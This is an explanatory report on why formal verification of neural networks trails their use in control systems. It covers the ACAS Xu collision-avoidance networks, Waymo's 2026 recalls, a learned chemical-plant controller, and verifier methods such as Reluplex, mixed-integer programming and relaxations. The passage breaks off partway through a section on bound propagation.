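# Why the formal verification of neural networks lags behind their use in cyber-physical and industrial control systems

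## Neural networks in control systems and what it means to verify one

A control system measures a physical process and acts on it to keep it near a desired condition. Thermostats, autopilots and chemical plant regulators are all control systems. In most of them, an engineer wrote the rule that turns measurements into actions. A neural network can replace that rule. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from data. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, dates the first attempts to use networks this way to the 1960s. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, list autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems among the present uses.

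For many older, simpler controllers, engineers can prove before switching on the machine that the process will settle where it should. Few neural networks come with a similar proof. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on an annual contest between verification tools, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that systems based on deep learning "largely lack formal guarantees on their behavior". Why networks enter control loops without such proofs depends a good deal on what a proof has to cover. Formal verification usually means a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set.

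### The control loop and the network's place in it

Engineers call the physical process the plant, whether it is an aircraft or a cooling tower. At each time step t the plant has a state xₜ, the numbers that describe its present condition, such as temperatures or positions and speeds. Sensors turn the state into a measurement yₜ, which may be noisy or incomplete. The controller takes the measurement and a reference value rₜ, the condition that the operators want, and computes a control action uₜ, such as a fan speed. The action changes the plant, and the cycle repeats:

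xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, uₜ),  yₜ = h(xₜ),  uₜ = κ(rₜ, yₜ)

Here g stands for the behaviour of the plant, h for the sensors and κ for the controller.

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues at the particle physics laboratory, distinguishes three roles for a network in this loop. First, it can replace κ and act as the controller. CERN has such a network for a cooling tower. It imitates model predictive control, which picks each action by solving an optimisation problem over a model of the plant. Second, a network can replace or supplement g, as a learned model of the plant, when the physics is too complicated to write down. Third, it can estimate a parameter from a signal, as in CERN's radiation monitors, where a network calculates a correction for extremely small currents. The role affects how much there is to prove, because a controller's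 error acts on the plant and so changes the next measurement, while an estimator's error does harm only through whatever uses the estimate.

Most verification research concerns feedforward networks, in which information flows from input to output without cycles. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. The commonest choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A network with n hidden layers then computes

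a₀ = x,  aᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, n,  f(x) = Wₙ₊₁aₙ + bₙ₊₁

Each step in a neural network's computation is simple, but the network is hard to verify because there are many steps and because the ReLU has a kink at zero.

### What engineers can prove about other controllers

A small example shows what a network gives up. Suppose a plant follows xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, where x is the deviation from the desired value. Left alone, any deviation grows by a fifth at each step. The linear controller uₜ = −0.5xₜ turns the loop into xₜ₊₁ = 0.7xₜ, so every deviation shrinks by 30% per step, however large it was at the start. That one line is a complete proof of stability. Plants with many state variables need only slightly more work: if xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ and uₜ = −Kxₜ, the loop is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix A − BK has an absolute value below 1, and a computer can check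 that in moments. (The proof holds for the equations. A real valve that is already fully open no longer behaves linearly.)

If a ReLU network f replaces the controller, the system becomes xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + f(xₜ). For any input, each neuron is either active or at zero, and each pattern of active neurons gives a different linear law. The law can change at every step. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns in theory, though far fewer matter in practice, and no single eigenvalue check covers them all. Model predictive control is also nonlinear, but the engineer writes the safety limits into the optimisation problem, which is why Fink and colleagues credit model-based control with guarantees "by construction".

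Conventional software can also be nonlinear and full of branches, but it has a written design. If a collision-avoidance program treats an intruder dead ahead as a special case, somebody wrote the code for that case, and a reviewer can compare it with the requirement. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the common view of neural networks as programs that emerge from data, without human guidance on how to perform the computation. No particular weight in such a program handles head-on encounters, so a verifier has to reason about the whole function, from its inputs to its outputs.

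### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Much of the research has centred on one set of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which is intended to succeed the system that large airliners carry today. Its designers worked out good advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a table that needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Current flight computers have much less. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite 512 megabytes for a recent model. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

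Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, made these prototypes the standard test for verifiers, and tools still competed on them in 2026. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and takes five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
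- the angle to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

It produces five scores, one for each possible advisory: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

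### The verification problem

Nearly all verification tools address a question of one form. Given a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, is it true that

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))?

A tool looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P and whose output breaks Q. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

The best-known ACAS Xu requirement, property 3, is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing. In Katz and colleagues' formal version, P holds when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Q holds when "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The requirement applied to 42 of the 45 networks; the other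 three cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for at least another minute. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 in just under eight hours of computing.

They tested ten properties, with mixed results. One network broke a rule that it should either repeat a "weak left" advisory or declare the conflict over, and the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks to which it applied. The researchers later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample can therefore be a reason to change the requirement rather than the network.

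When nobody can write down what the right output is, researchers often turn to local robustness: small changes to one given input must not change the output by much. Cordeiro and colleagues write it for a network f and an input x̂ as

for all x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

where the double bars measure distance and ε and δ are small constants. For a network that picks one of several options, the usual version requires the same choice throughout the neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues checked that version at five arbitrary inputs of one ACAS Xu network. At three of them they proved that the advisory stayed the same for changes of up to 0.1 in any input, the largest they tried. At the other two, the safe limit lay somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. This is useful to know about five points, but it leaves the space between them unexamined, and a network can be perfectly robust around an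 input while giving the wrong advice there.

In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019) call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the tool returns "holds". Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier is sound, never returns "unknown", and reports only real violations.

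The difference appears even with two neurons. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so its output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A verifier might be asked to prove that the output stays below 1.5 on that interval. A quick method bounds each neuron separately, finds that each lies between 0 and 1, and adds the bounds to get a range from 0 to 2. This range contains every possible output, so the method is sound, but it is too wide to prove the claim. If the verifier splits the inputs at zero, one neuron outputs zero in each half, and the range tightens to between 0 and 1, which is enough for the proof. Many verifiers work roughly this way on a much larger scale. The field treats a wrong answer as worse than an inconclusive one. In VNN-COMP's scoring, a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

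### Why tests are not enough, and why one network is not the whole loop

The obvious alternative to formal verification is extensive testing, which engineers have always done with controllers. Developers ran 1.5 million simulated encounters to assess the collision-avoidance system. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient, because a network accepts a continuous range of inputs and can fail on an input between any two that were tested.

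Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that this worry was justified. They searched backwards from near collisions to find starting positions that lead to them, and usually found one in less than a minute. For comparison, they also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million randomly simulated encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch turned up about 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches found none. A team that had run one of those batches could easily have concluded that this case was safe.

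Testing can amount to a proof if a controller rounds its inputs to a limited set of values, because a computer can then try every one. Without such rounding, the number of possible inputs is still finite because computers store numbers with limited precision. But five 32-bit inputs allow about 10⁴⁸ combinations, far too many to test.

Bak and Tran's near collisions also show the limits of property 3. Proving that property is an example of open-loop verification, which checks a network's outputs for a set of inputs and leaves out the plant. At the speeds the property specifies, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the remaining distance in less than a second, while the system updates its advice only once a second. The 42 proofs are correct, but they provide very little evidence about whether the aircraft avoid each other.

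Closed-loop verification checks how the network and the plant behave together over time. The requirement applies to the plant's state, xₜ, which must stay inside a safe set at every step t. The ACAS Xu networks failed this test even though Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks' advice turned it back.

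Some closed-loop proofs cover a fixed number of steps. Others cover all future time with a certificate function V, which the engineer chooses to assign a number to each state. If V is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and the loop lowers it at every step, the plant must settle at the desired state. For the linear loop above, V(x) = x² works because (0.7x)² = 0.49x² is smaller than x² unless x is zero. Li and colleagues apply the same condition to networks. The condition must hold for every state in a region, so it again has the "for all x" form, but the function to check now contains the plant and V as well as the network.

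### Five explanations and an opposing view

Researchers have offered five explanations for the shortage of proofs. The first is that verification algorithms do not scale, because the time an exact analysis takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The second is that each output of the network affects its next input, so, as Everett explains, any imprecision in the analysis compounds from step to step. The third is that requirements are hard to write. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that "avoid collisions" is easy to state for a whole vehicle but hard to translate into a requirement on the component that interprets its camera images. The fourth, which Cordeiro and colleagues stress, is that the proof may not apply to the program that runs, since verifiers often reason about an idealised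 network in real numbers while the machine computes with rounded ones. The fifth is that standards, skills and incentives do not lead anyone to produce a proof. Fink and colleagues observe, for instance, that IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks for safety functions.

The opposing view is that safety need not depend on verifying the network. For collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues defend a version of this view in which a lookup table overrides the network at every grid point where the network's advice is known to be wrong.

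## What is deployed and what has been proved

The missing proofs matter because neural networks are used outside the laboratory. By late 2026, they were driving taxis without human drivers, and a controller that learned by trial and error had been setting two valves in a Japanese chemical plant for more than four years. The consequences of a missing proof depend on what stands between the learned component and the physical system. Some components act on the system directly, while others only advise a person or another program, or act through conventional software that can overrule them.

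### Cars

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). In September it expanded to 14 cities by opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

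Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is on roughly 800 times as many vehicles. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) estimates that 3,203,754 Teslas have it. The software acts directly on the car in both fleets. Tesla's steers, accelerates and brakes, but unlike the other fleet's, it requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary.

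Learned models do most of the driving in Waymo's cars, judging by Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One network combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a description of the surroundings. Another, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car. The vision-language model is too slow to control the car in real time and only advises. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, for example, the model can prompt the rest of the system to turn around or take another route.

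Waymo uses a technique called distillation, in which large "teacher" models are used to train smaller "student" models. The teachers are too big to run on a vehicle, so the car runs the students. A student imitates its teacher but is a different function, with different weights, so any proof about the car's behaviour would have to be about the student.

Even the students are part of a trend towards larger networks. Developers once used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. Waymo, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), dismisses that approach as "modular spaghetti" and recommends a few large models. Some competitors go further, towards a pure end-to-end design in which a single network turns raw camera pixels into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says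 there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

End-to-end designs do make verification harder, although Waymo has an obvious commercial interest in that warning. A verifier needs a condition to check. If the software keeps an explicit list of the objects around the car, an engineer can require that every planned path stay at least a metre from every listed cyclist. If the software goes straight from pixels to steering, the engineer first has to define which patterns of pixels show a cyclist. Waymo compromises by training the components end to end but having them produce explicit objects and road layouts along the way, partly so that other software can check the planned path against them.

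A separate validation layer does this checking on board. It compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop the car from following one that breaks them. In the run-time assurance that engineers use elsewhere, a simple trusted mechanism overrides a complicated one. Waymo's layer seems to play a similar role, but Waymo describes it as AI-based too and says that it incorporates reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results), so the layer may itself need checking.

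Waymo's vocabulary can mislead readers from formal methods. The company writes that the validation layer "verifies" trajectories and that its safety is "proven, not just promised". The layer checks one path at a time, while the car is driving. The rest of the evidence Waymo describes is simulation, automated critiques of the driving and more than 200 million driverless miles. Neither of its two accounts mentions a mathematical proof about any of the networks.

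### Recalls and an open investigation

Waymo recalled most of its fleet twice in 2026. The company described the earlier recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be impassable and slowed the taxi down, but kept driving.

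In this case the software detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so the failure is one of the easier ones to describe in the form P ⇒ Q: if the software reports possibly impassable water ahead, the planned path must stop short of it. The condition starts from the software's own report, so nobody has to define a flood in terms of pixels. As a more practical first remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent fix.

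The second recall concerned motorway construction zones and covered 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones on six occasions in April. Waymo restricted motorway driving and made some changes. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. This case is much harder for a verifier, because a network cannot apply the rule "do not enter a construction zone" if it has not recognised the zone.

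Waymo started to install new software on 16 June, and every driverless vehicle had it by 29 June, which is fast for a recall. Such quick updates would make a proof hard to maintain, because a proof about one set of weights does not apply to the next.

The filings do not show whether the learned components were at fault. Both list the whole automated driving system as the faulty component and leave the space for describing the cause blank. Learned models very probably played a part, since they handle recognition and path planning in Waymo's cars, but a verification researcher could not tell from these documents which network to examine or what property it had violated.

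NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in reduced visibility. The investigation began in October 2024 and moved to a more thorough stage, called an engineering analysis, in March 2026. NHTSA's summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is in the part of the software that should detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and warn the driver. The agency was still requesting information from Tesla in July (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), so this remains an allegation. If it is correct, it weakens the case for relying on the human as a backstop, because a driver who gets no warning may have very little time to take over.

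### A chemical plant and a particle accelerator

The best-documented learned controller in industry runs part of a distillation process at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers already handled most of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves on one tower about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose this task because the usual methods had not solved it.

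Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company and its supplier, Yokogawa, introduced the controller. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. Engineers then reviewed its actions and retrained it if they found its behaviour hard to explain. For the next six months the controller only made recommendations, and operators reviewed each one and typed in those they accepted. It took direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran the process for 35 days without an operator taking over or any product falling outside its specification.

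Over the following year, the controller used 40% less steam than manual control while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, Yokogawa (2023) reported when ENEOS formally adopted it. By 2026 it had been running for more than four years. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes it as a normal part of operations. All of this comes from companies with a commercial interest (Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage), but four years of continued use would be hard to explain if the controller did not work.

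The controller acts directly on the valves, but only within limits set by conventional rules. The plant's alarms remain active, as do the interlocks that automatically prevent dangerous operations, and operators can switch the controller off. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". If the other barriers are adequate, an error by the controller should cause financial losses rather than deaths, so a proof about the controller would be less valuable.

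Yokogawa's controller may not be a neural network. The company describes its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, as reinforcement learning. Kernel methods are a different family of learned functions, which base their output on how similar a new situation is to stored examples. The plant is still a useful case because the same questions arise for any controller that nobody wrote by hand. It also shows that size cannot be the only reason for a missing proof. A controller that sets two valves on a slow process should be far easier to verify than a robotaxi, yet neither Yokogawa's announcement nor the Control Global article mentions formal verification.

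One benefit Yokogawa lists is that the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. To an operator this is evidence of robustness, but a closed-loop proof applies only to a particular model of the plant. After the modifications, somebody would have had to check that this model still matched the plant and perhaps redo the proof.

CERN is more interested in formal methods but makes less routine use of neural networks. Besides the cooling tower and the radiation monitors, Fink and colleagues list two projects that involve the accelerators. One uses reinforcement learning with neural networks to steer particle beams. The other uses a network to help align crystal collimators, devices that remove stray particles from the beam of the Large Hadron Collider. CERN plans to install the collimators during a long shutdown, and researchers there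 are already studying whether they can verify the alignment network's robustness. It is unusual to study this before deployment. ENEOS deployed its system without such a study, and so did Waymo, as far as its accounts show.

### How engineers check learned controllers

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, a 2019 literature review by Zhang and Li, shows where the field stood before most of these deployments. They searched six digital libraries, found 950 papers and selected 83, published between 2011 and 2018. Formal proof was one of several interests in these papers, which fell into five groups: making networks robust, helping them survive failures, measuring test completeness, assuring safety properties, and making networks easier to interpret.

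Zhang and Li also compared the papers with the goals of IEC 61508-3, the software part of a general standard for functional safety. Correctness and fault tolerance had received plenty of attention and repeatability little, while none of the 83 papers dealt with common cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. That omission looks more serious now than in 2019. If a robotaxi's planner and its validation layer were trained on similar data, both might make the same error in an unusual scene. A related problem occurs across fleets, as when the seven cars in the Bay Area, all running the same generation of software, made the same kind of mistake on the same day.

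At the time, much of the industrial use was still tentative. Zhang and Li, for example, describe networks that researchers had considered for diagnosing faults and distributing power economically in electricity grids. They also distinguish networks that learn only during development, whose weights are fixed before they enter service, from networks that go on learning in operation. The distinction remains important because a tool can analyse the first kind in advance, but the second needs checks while it runs.

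*Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares two versions of each of eight control systems, one with a conventional controller and one with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The systems, which include adaptive cruise control, a wind turbine, a chemical reactor and a rocket landing, were all modelled in Simulink, a program in which engineers design control systems as block diagrams. On average, the versions with neural networks had 25.7% more core blocks and 20.5% more connections between blocks.

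These percentages probably understate the difference because they measure the diagram around the network. A whole network can be represented by a single block, so a controller with a million weights can look as simple as one with a hundred.

Yusuf and Gaaloul tested both versions with falsification, which they treat as the standard approach for cyber-physical systems. A falsification tool runs the simulation repeatedly, choosing inputs that seem likely to violate a requirement. Any violation it finds gives engineers a concrete failure to fix, but because falsification is a form of testing, finding none does not prove that the requirement always holds. An engineer who says that a learned controller has been "verified" may mean only that falsification found no violations.

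*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the issue of assuring autonomous systems "remains unresolved". The report grew out of a June 2024 workshop with 30 participants, many of them specialists in formal methods, so it records expert opinion rather than survey data on industry practice. It finds that current practice largely mirrors the methods used for ordinary cyber-physical systems. Some suitable techniques are well known in universities but have never come into regular use in industry, while other problems have no known solution yet.

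In one of the report's case studies, on a robotic arm meant to grab debris in space, researchers wrote down 20 requirements, proved some properties with a program verifier and used monitors to catch violations during operation. Tests on physical hardware then exposed limitations that had not shown up in simulation. In another, on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables, researchers verified neural networks that label the contents of sonar images, as well as some aspects of the closed loop. Some real robots therefore carry verified neural networks, but the networks in the underwater vehicle interpret sonar for the rest of the system and do not steer.

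### The sizes of deployed and verified networks

Waymo's two accounts and Yokogawa's announcement do not give parameter counts, so they do not allow a direct comparison between the size of a robotaxi's networks and that of the largest network with a proof.

Even with those numbers, the comparison would need care. AI companies usually measure networks in parameters, which are the weights plus the constants (biases) that each layer adds. Verification researchers often count neurons, especially ReLUs, because each ReLU can force a verifier to consider two cases. The ratio of parameters to neurons varies with the type of layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons that takes input from 1,000 others has about a million parameters. A convolutional layer, which slides one small filter across an image, can have far more neurons than parameters. A filter with nine weights and one bias, applied to an image of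 a million pixels, produces about a million neurons from ten parameters.

Each of the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks has 300 neurons and 13,305 parameters. Together they have about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each. Fink and colleagues put the state of the art in verification at networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs, including some networks that take photographs as input.

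Networks also differ in how many inputs they take. A collision-avoidance network receives five numbers, whereas a colour image of one million pixels contains three million. A Waymo car combines images with radar and lidar data over time.

A proof also covers only the property and the set of inputs chosen for it. Tools that can handle photographs mostly prove local robustness around a single picture. An engineer may learn less about safety from such a proof for a large network than from a proof about a small controller and its plant. The table therefore gives the property next to the size.

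| System | What the learned part does | Size | Evidence or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis, in service | Perceives, predicts and plans; acts directly, subject to a partly learned validation layer | Not stated in Waymo's accounts | Simulation, on-board checks and road miles; Waymo mentions no formal proof |
| ENEOS Materials distillation tower, in service | Sets two valves within rule-based limits; may not be a neural network | Not stated in Yokogawa's announcement | Simulation, six months of operator review and more than four years of operation |
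| Aircraft collision-avoidance prototypes, research | Choose one of five advisories from five inputs | 300 neurons and 13,305 parameters per network | Property 3 for 42 of 45 networks, for a narrow range of head-on encounters |
| Largest networks within reach of current tools, according to Fink and colleagues | Various tasks, including image classification | Up to tens of thousands of ReLUs | Mostly local robustness around one given input |
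| Example network in Li and colleagues' tutorial | Predicts the next state of a plant with one state variable | 32 neurons and 321 parameters | Guaranteed bounds on the next state, for starting states between −1 and 1 |

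## Explanation one: verification algorithms do not scale

Many people who build verifiers blame the lack of proofs on computing time. In principle, a computer could verify any ReLU network exactly by checking every pattern of active neurons, but the time this takes can double with each additional neuron. At that rate, a tool that needed a minute for one network would need over a century for a network with 26 more neurons.

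### The search for the worst input

A verifier can reduce most requirements to a single number. If a network's output y must never exceed 0.25, for example, its safety margin at an input x is m(x) = 0.25 − y, which is negative wherever the network breaks the requirement. For property 3 of the aircraft networks, the margin is the score of "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores. Ties aside, a property holds if the smallest margin over the whole set X of allowed inputs,

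m* = min m(x) for x in X,

is at least zero. Verification is therefore a global optimisation problem. One bad input anywhere in X settles the question, however good the others are.

The margin at any single input is an upper limit on m*. If that margin is −0.1, the property is false and the input is a counterexample. Tools usually search for counterexamples by gradient descent. They start at some input, calculate the direction in which the margin falls fastest, take a small step that way and repeat. This is quick because it uses the same software and chips as training.

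A proof needs a lower limit, a number that the margin is guaranteed never to fall below. Gradient descent cannot provide one. The margin of a neural network is usually a non-convex function, with many separate valleys, and Li and colleagues point out that gradient descent typically finds only a local minimum, the bottom of whichever valley it started in. (A convex function has no such false bottoms, so for convex functions the difficulty would disappear.)

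One benchmark in the annual VNN-COMP contest contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where gradient methods have trouble finding them. According to Ladner and colleagues, in 2026 SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches by gradient descent, found none of them, while the contest's winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, found 45. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had designed the benchmark, but a rival tool also found 39. An engineer who relied on gradient descent alone would have had no reason to doubt these networks.

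### What NP-completeness does and does not show

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks, which means deciding whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

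The problem is in NP because fixing which neurons are active makes the network linear. Linear programming can then quickly determine whether any input with that pattern breaks the property.

To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, researchers translate logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, each variable is either true or false, and the aim is to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A single neuron can then check that clause:

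ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

For true-or-false inputs, this equals 0 if at least one part of the clause is true and 1 if all three are false. The sum of these neurons is zero only when every clause is satisfied. To rule out values like a = 0.5, the network also sums ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all variables. This term is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both sums zero is a solution to the puzzle. If a verifier could always decide quickly whether such an input exists, it could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

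This worst-case result implies that no algorithm will be fast on every network, unless all NP problems can be solved quickly. It does not imply that any particular controller is hard to verify. Controllers for equipment such as cooling towers are not trained to encode logic puzzles. Industry routinely solves NP-complete problems in scheduling and chip design, because the cases that come up in practice are often much easier than the worst ones.

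Verification tools can handle even some networks that encode logic puzzles. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each with 2 to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU networks. Four tools solved all 100 in 2026.

The difficulty also depends on the number of inputs. In the 3-SAT translation, a harder puzzle needs more inputs, whereas a controller may have only a handful. A layer of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, but if it receives just five inputs, geometry allows at most about 20 billion of them to occur. More layers add more patterns, so the problem is still large, but it is far smaller than the usual exponential estimate.

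### Exact solvers

Reluplex, the 2017 tool of Katz and colleagues, is named after the ReLU and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It gives each neuron two variables, one for its input (a weighted sum) and one for its output. The simplex method handles the linear relations between neurons while temporarily ignoring the ReLUs. If the current solution has a neuron with an input of 3 and an output of 1, Reluplex corrects one of the two numbers and continues. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only when the same neuron needs repeated correction.

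Reluplex puts off splitting, so it can often avoid checking most of the possible patterns. It is also complete, but Kaulen and colleagues note that the original runs on the aircraft networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Mixed-integer programming, another exact method, describes the network to a general-purpose optimisation program. Suppose the input z of a neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The neuron's output h then obeys four inequalities, in which s is a switch that can be only 0 or 1:

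h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ us,  h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 1, these constraints force h to equal z, and if s = 0, they force h to be zero. They describe a ReLU exactly, so engineers can pass the problem to a commercial solver developed over decades. If l were positive, the neuron would always be active and would need no switch. Verification researchers call such a neuron stable, and good estimates of l and u can make a problem much easier by showing that most neurons are stable.

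However, the solver may have to try both settings of every remaining switch. Exact methods also scale poorly, according to Li and colleagues, because they have limited ability to use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that made large neural networks practical. Exact solvers are still useful for small problems, and alpha-beta-CROWN itself uses mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks.

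### Relaxations

Relaxation takes less computation. Like the quick method in the earlier absolute-value example, it analyses a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain every output, so it can fail to prove a property that is true.

A network with two identical neurons shows how this goes wrong. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(x),  y = h₁ − h₂.

The output y is always zero, so the property y ≤ 0.25 is true. The simplest relaxation gives each neuron an interval, which is 0 to 1 for both h₁ and h₂. The resulting upper bound on y is 1 − 0 = 1, so the proof fails. This calculation combines the highest value of h₁, which occurs at x = 1, with the lowest value of h₂, which occurs only when x is zero or negative.

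Linear relaxation does better by keeping track of x. It starts from the four inequalities of mixed-integer programming but lets the switch s take any value between 0 and 1. The possible combinations of z and h then fill a triangle with the ReLU as its two lower sides and the following line as its upper side:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2, while h₂ is at least 0 and at least x. The largest possible difference occurs at x = 0, where h₁ could be 0.5 and h₂ could be 0. The upper limit on y has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but this is still too high to prove the property.

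More computing time would not help. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU between l and u, so no convex method that treats each neuron separately can improve on 0.5. The problem gets worse from layer to layer in a deep network. Each triangle's area is half the product of u and |l|, so if loose limits in one layer double both u and |l| in the next, the area there quadruples.

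To get past this barrier, a method can consider several neurons together. Semidefinite and polynomial optimisation do so by working with products of variables. They describe the ReLU with three conditions: h ≥ 0, h ≥ x and h(h − x) = 0. In the example, h₁ and h₂ − x are both at least zero, so their product is too, and the same is true of h₂ and h₁ − x. Adding the two products gives

2h₁h₂ ≥ h₁x + h₂x = h₁² + h₂²,

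where the last step uses h(h − x) = 0 for each neuron. It follows that (h₁ − h₂)² ≤ 0, and since a square cannot be negative, h₁ must equal h₂. This proves that y is exactly zero without considering any separate cases.

Solvers can look for arguments like this automatically, but this takes a lot of memory because they need a variable for every pair of neurons they multiply together. Including every pair takes about 45,000 variables for 300 neurons and about 50 million for 10,000, and products of three or four neurons require even more. Semidefinite and polynomial methods can therefore produce very tight limits for small systems but are hard to use on large ones.

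### Bound propagation and branching

The leading tools instead use looser bounds, which are faster to compute, and make up for the lost precision by splitting the problem into many pieces.

Bound propagation puts one straight line above each ReLU and one below it. In the example, the line above h₁ is (x + 1)/2, as before. The line below h₂ can be αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. This gives

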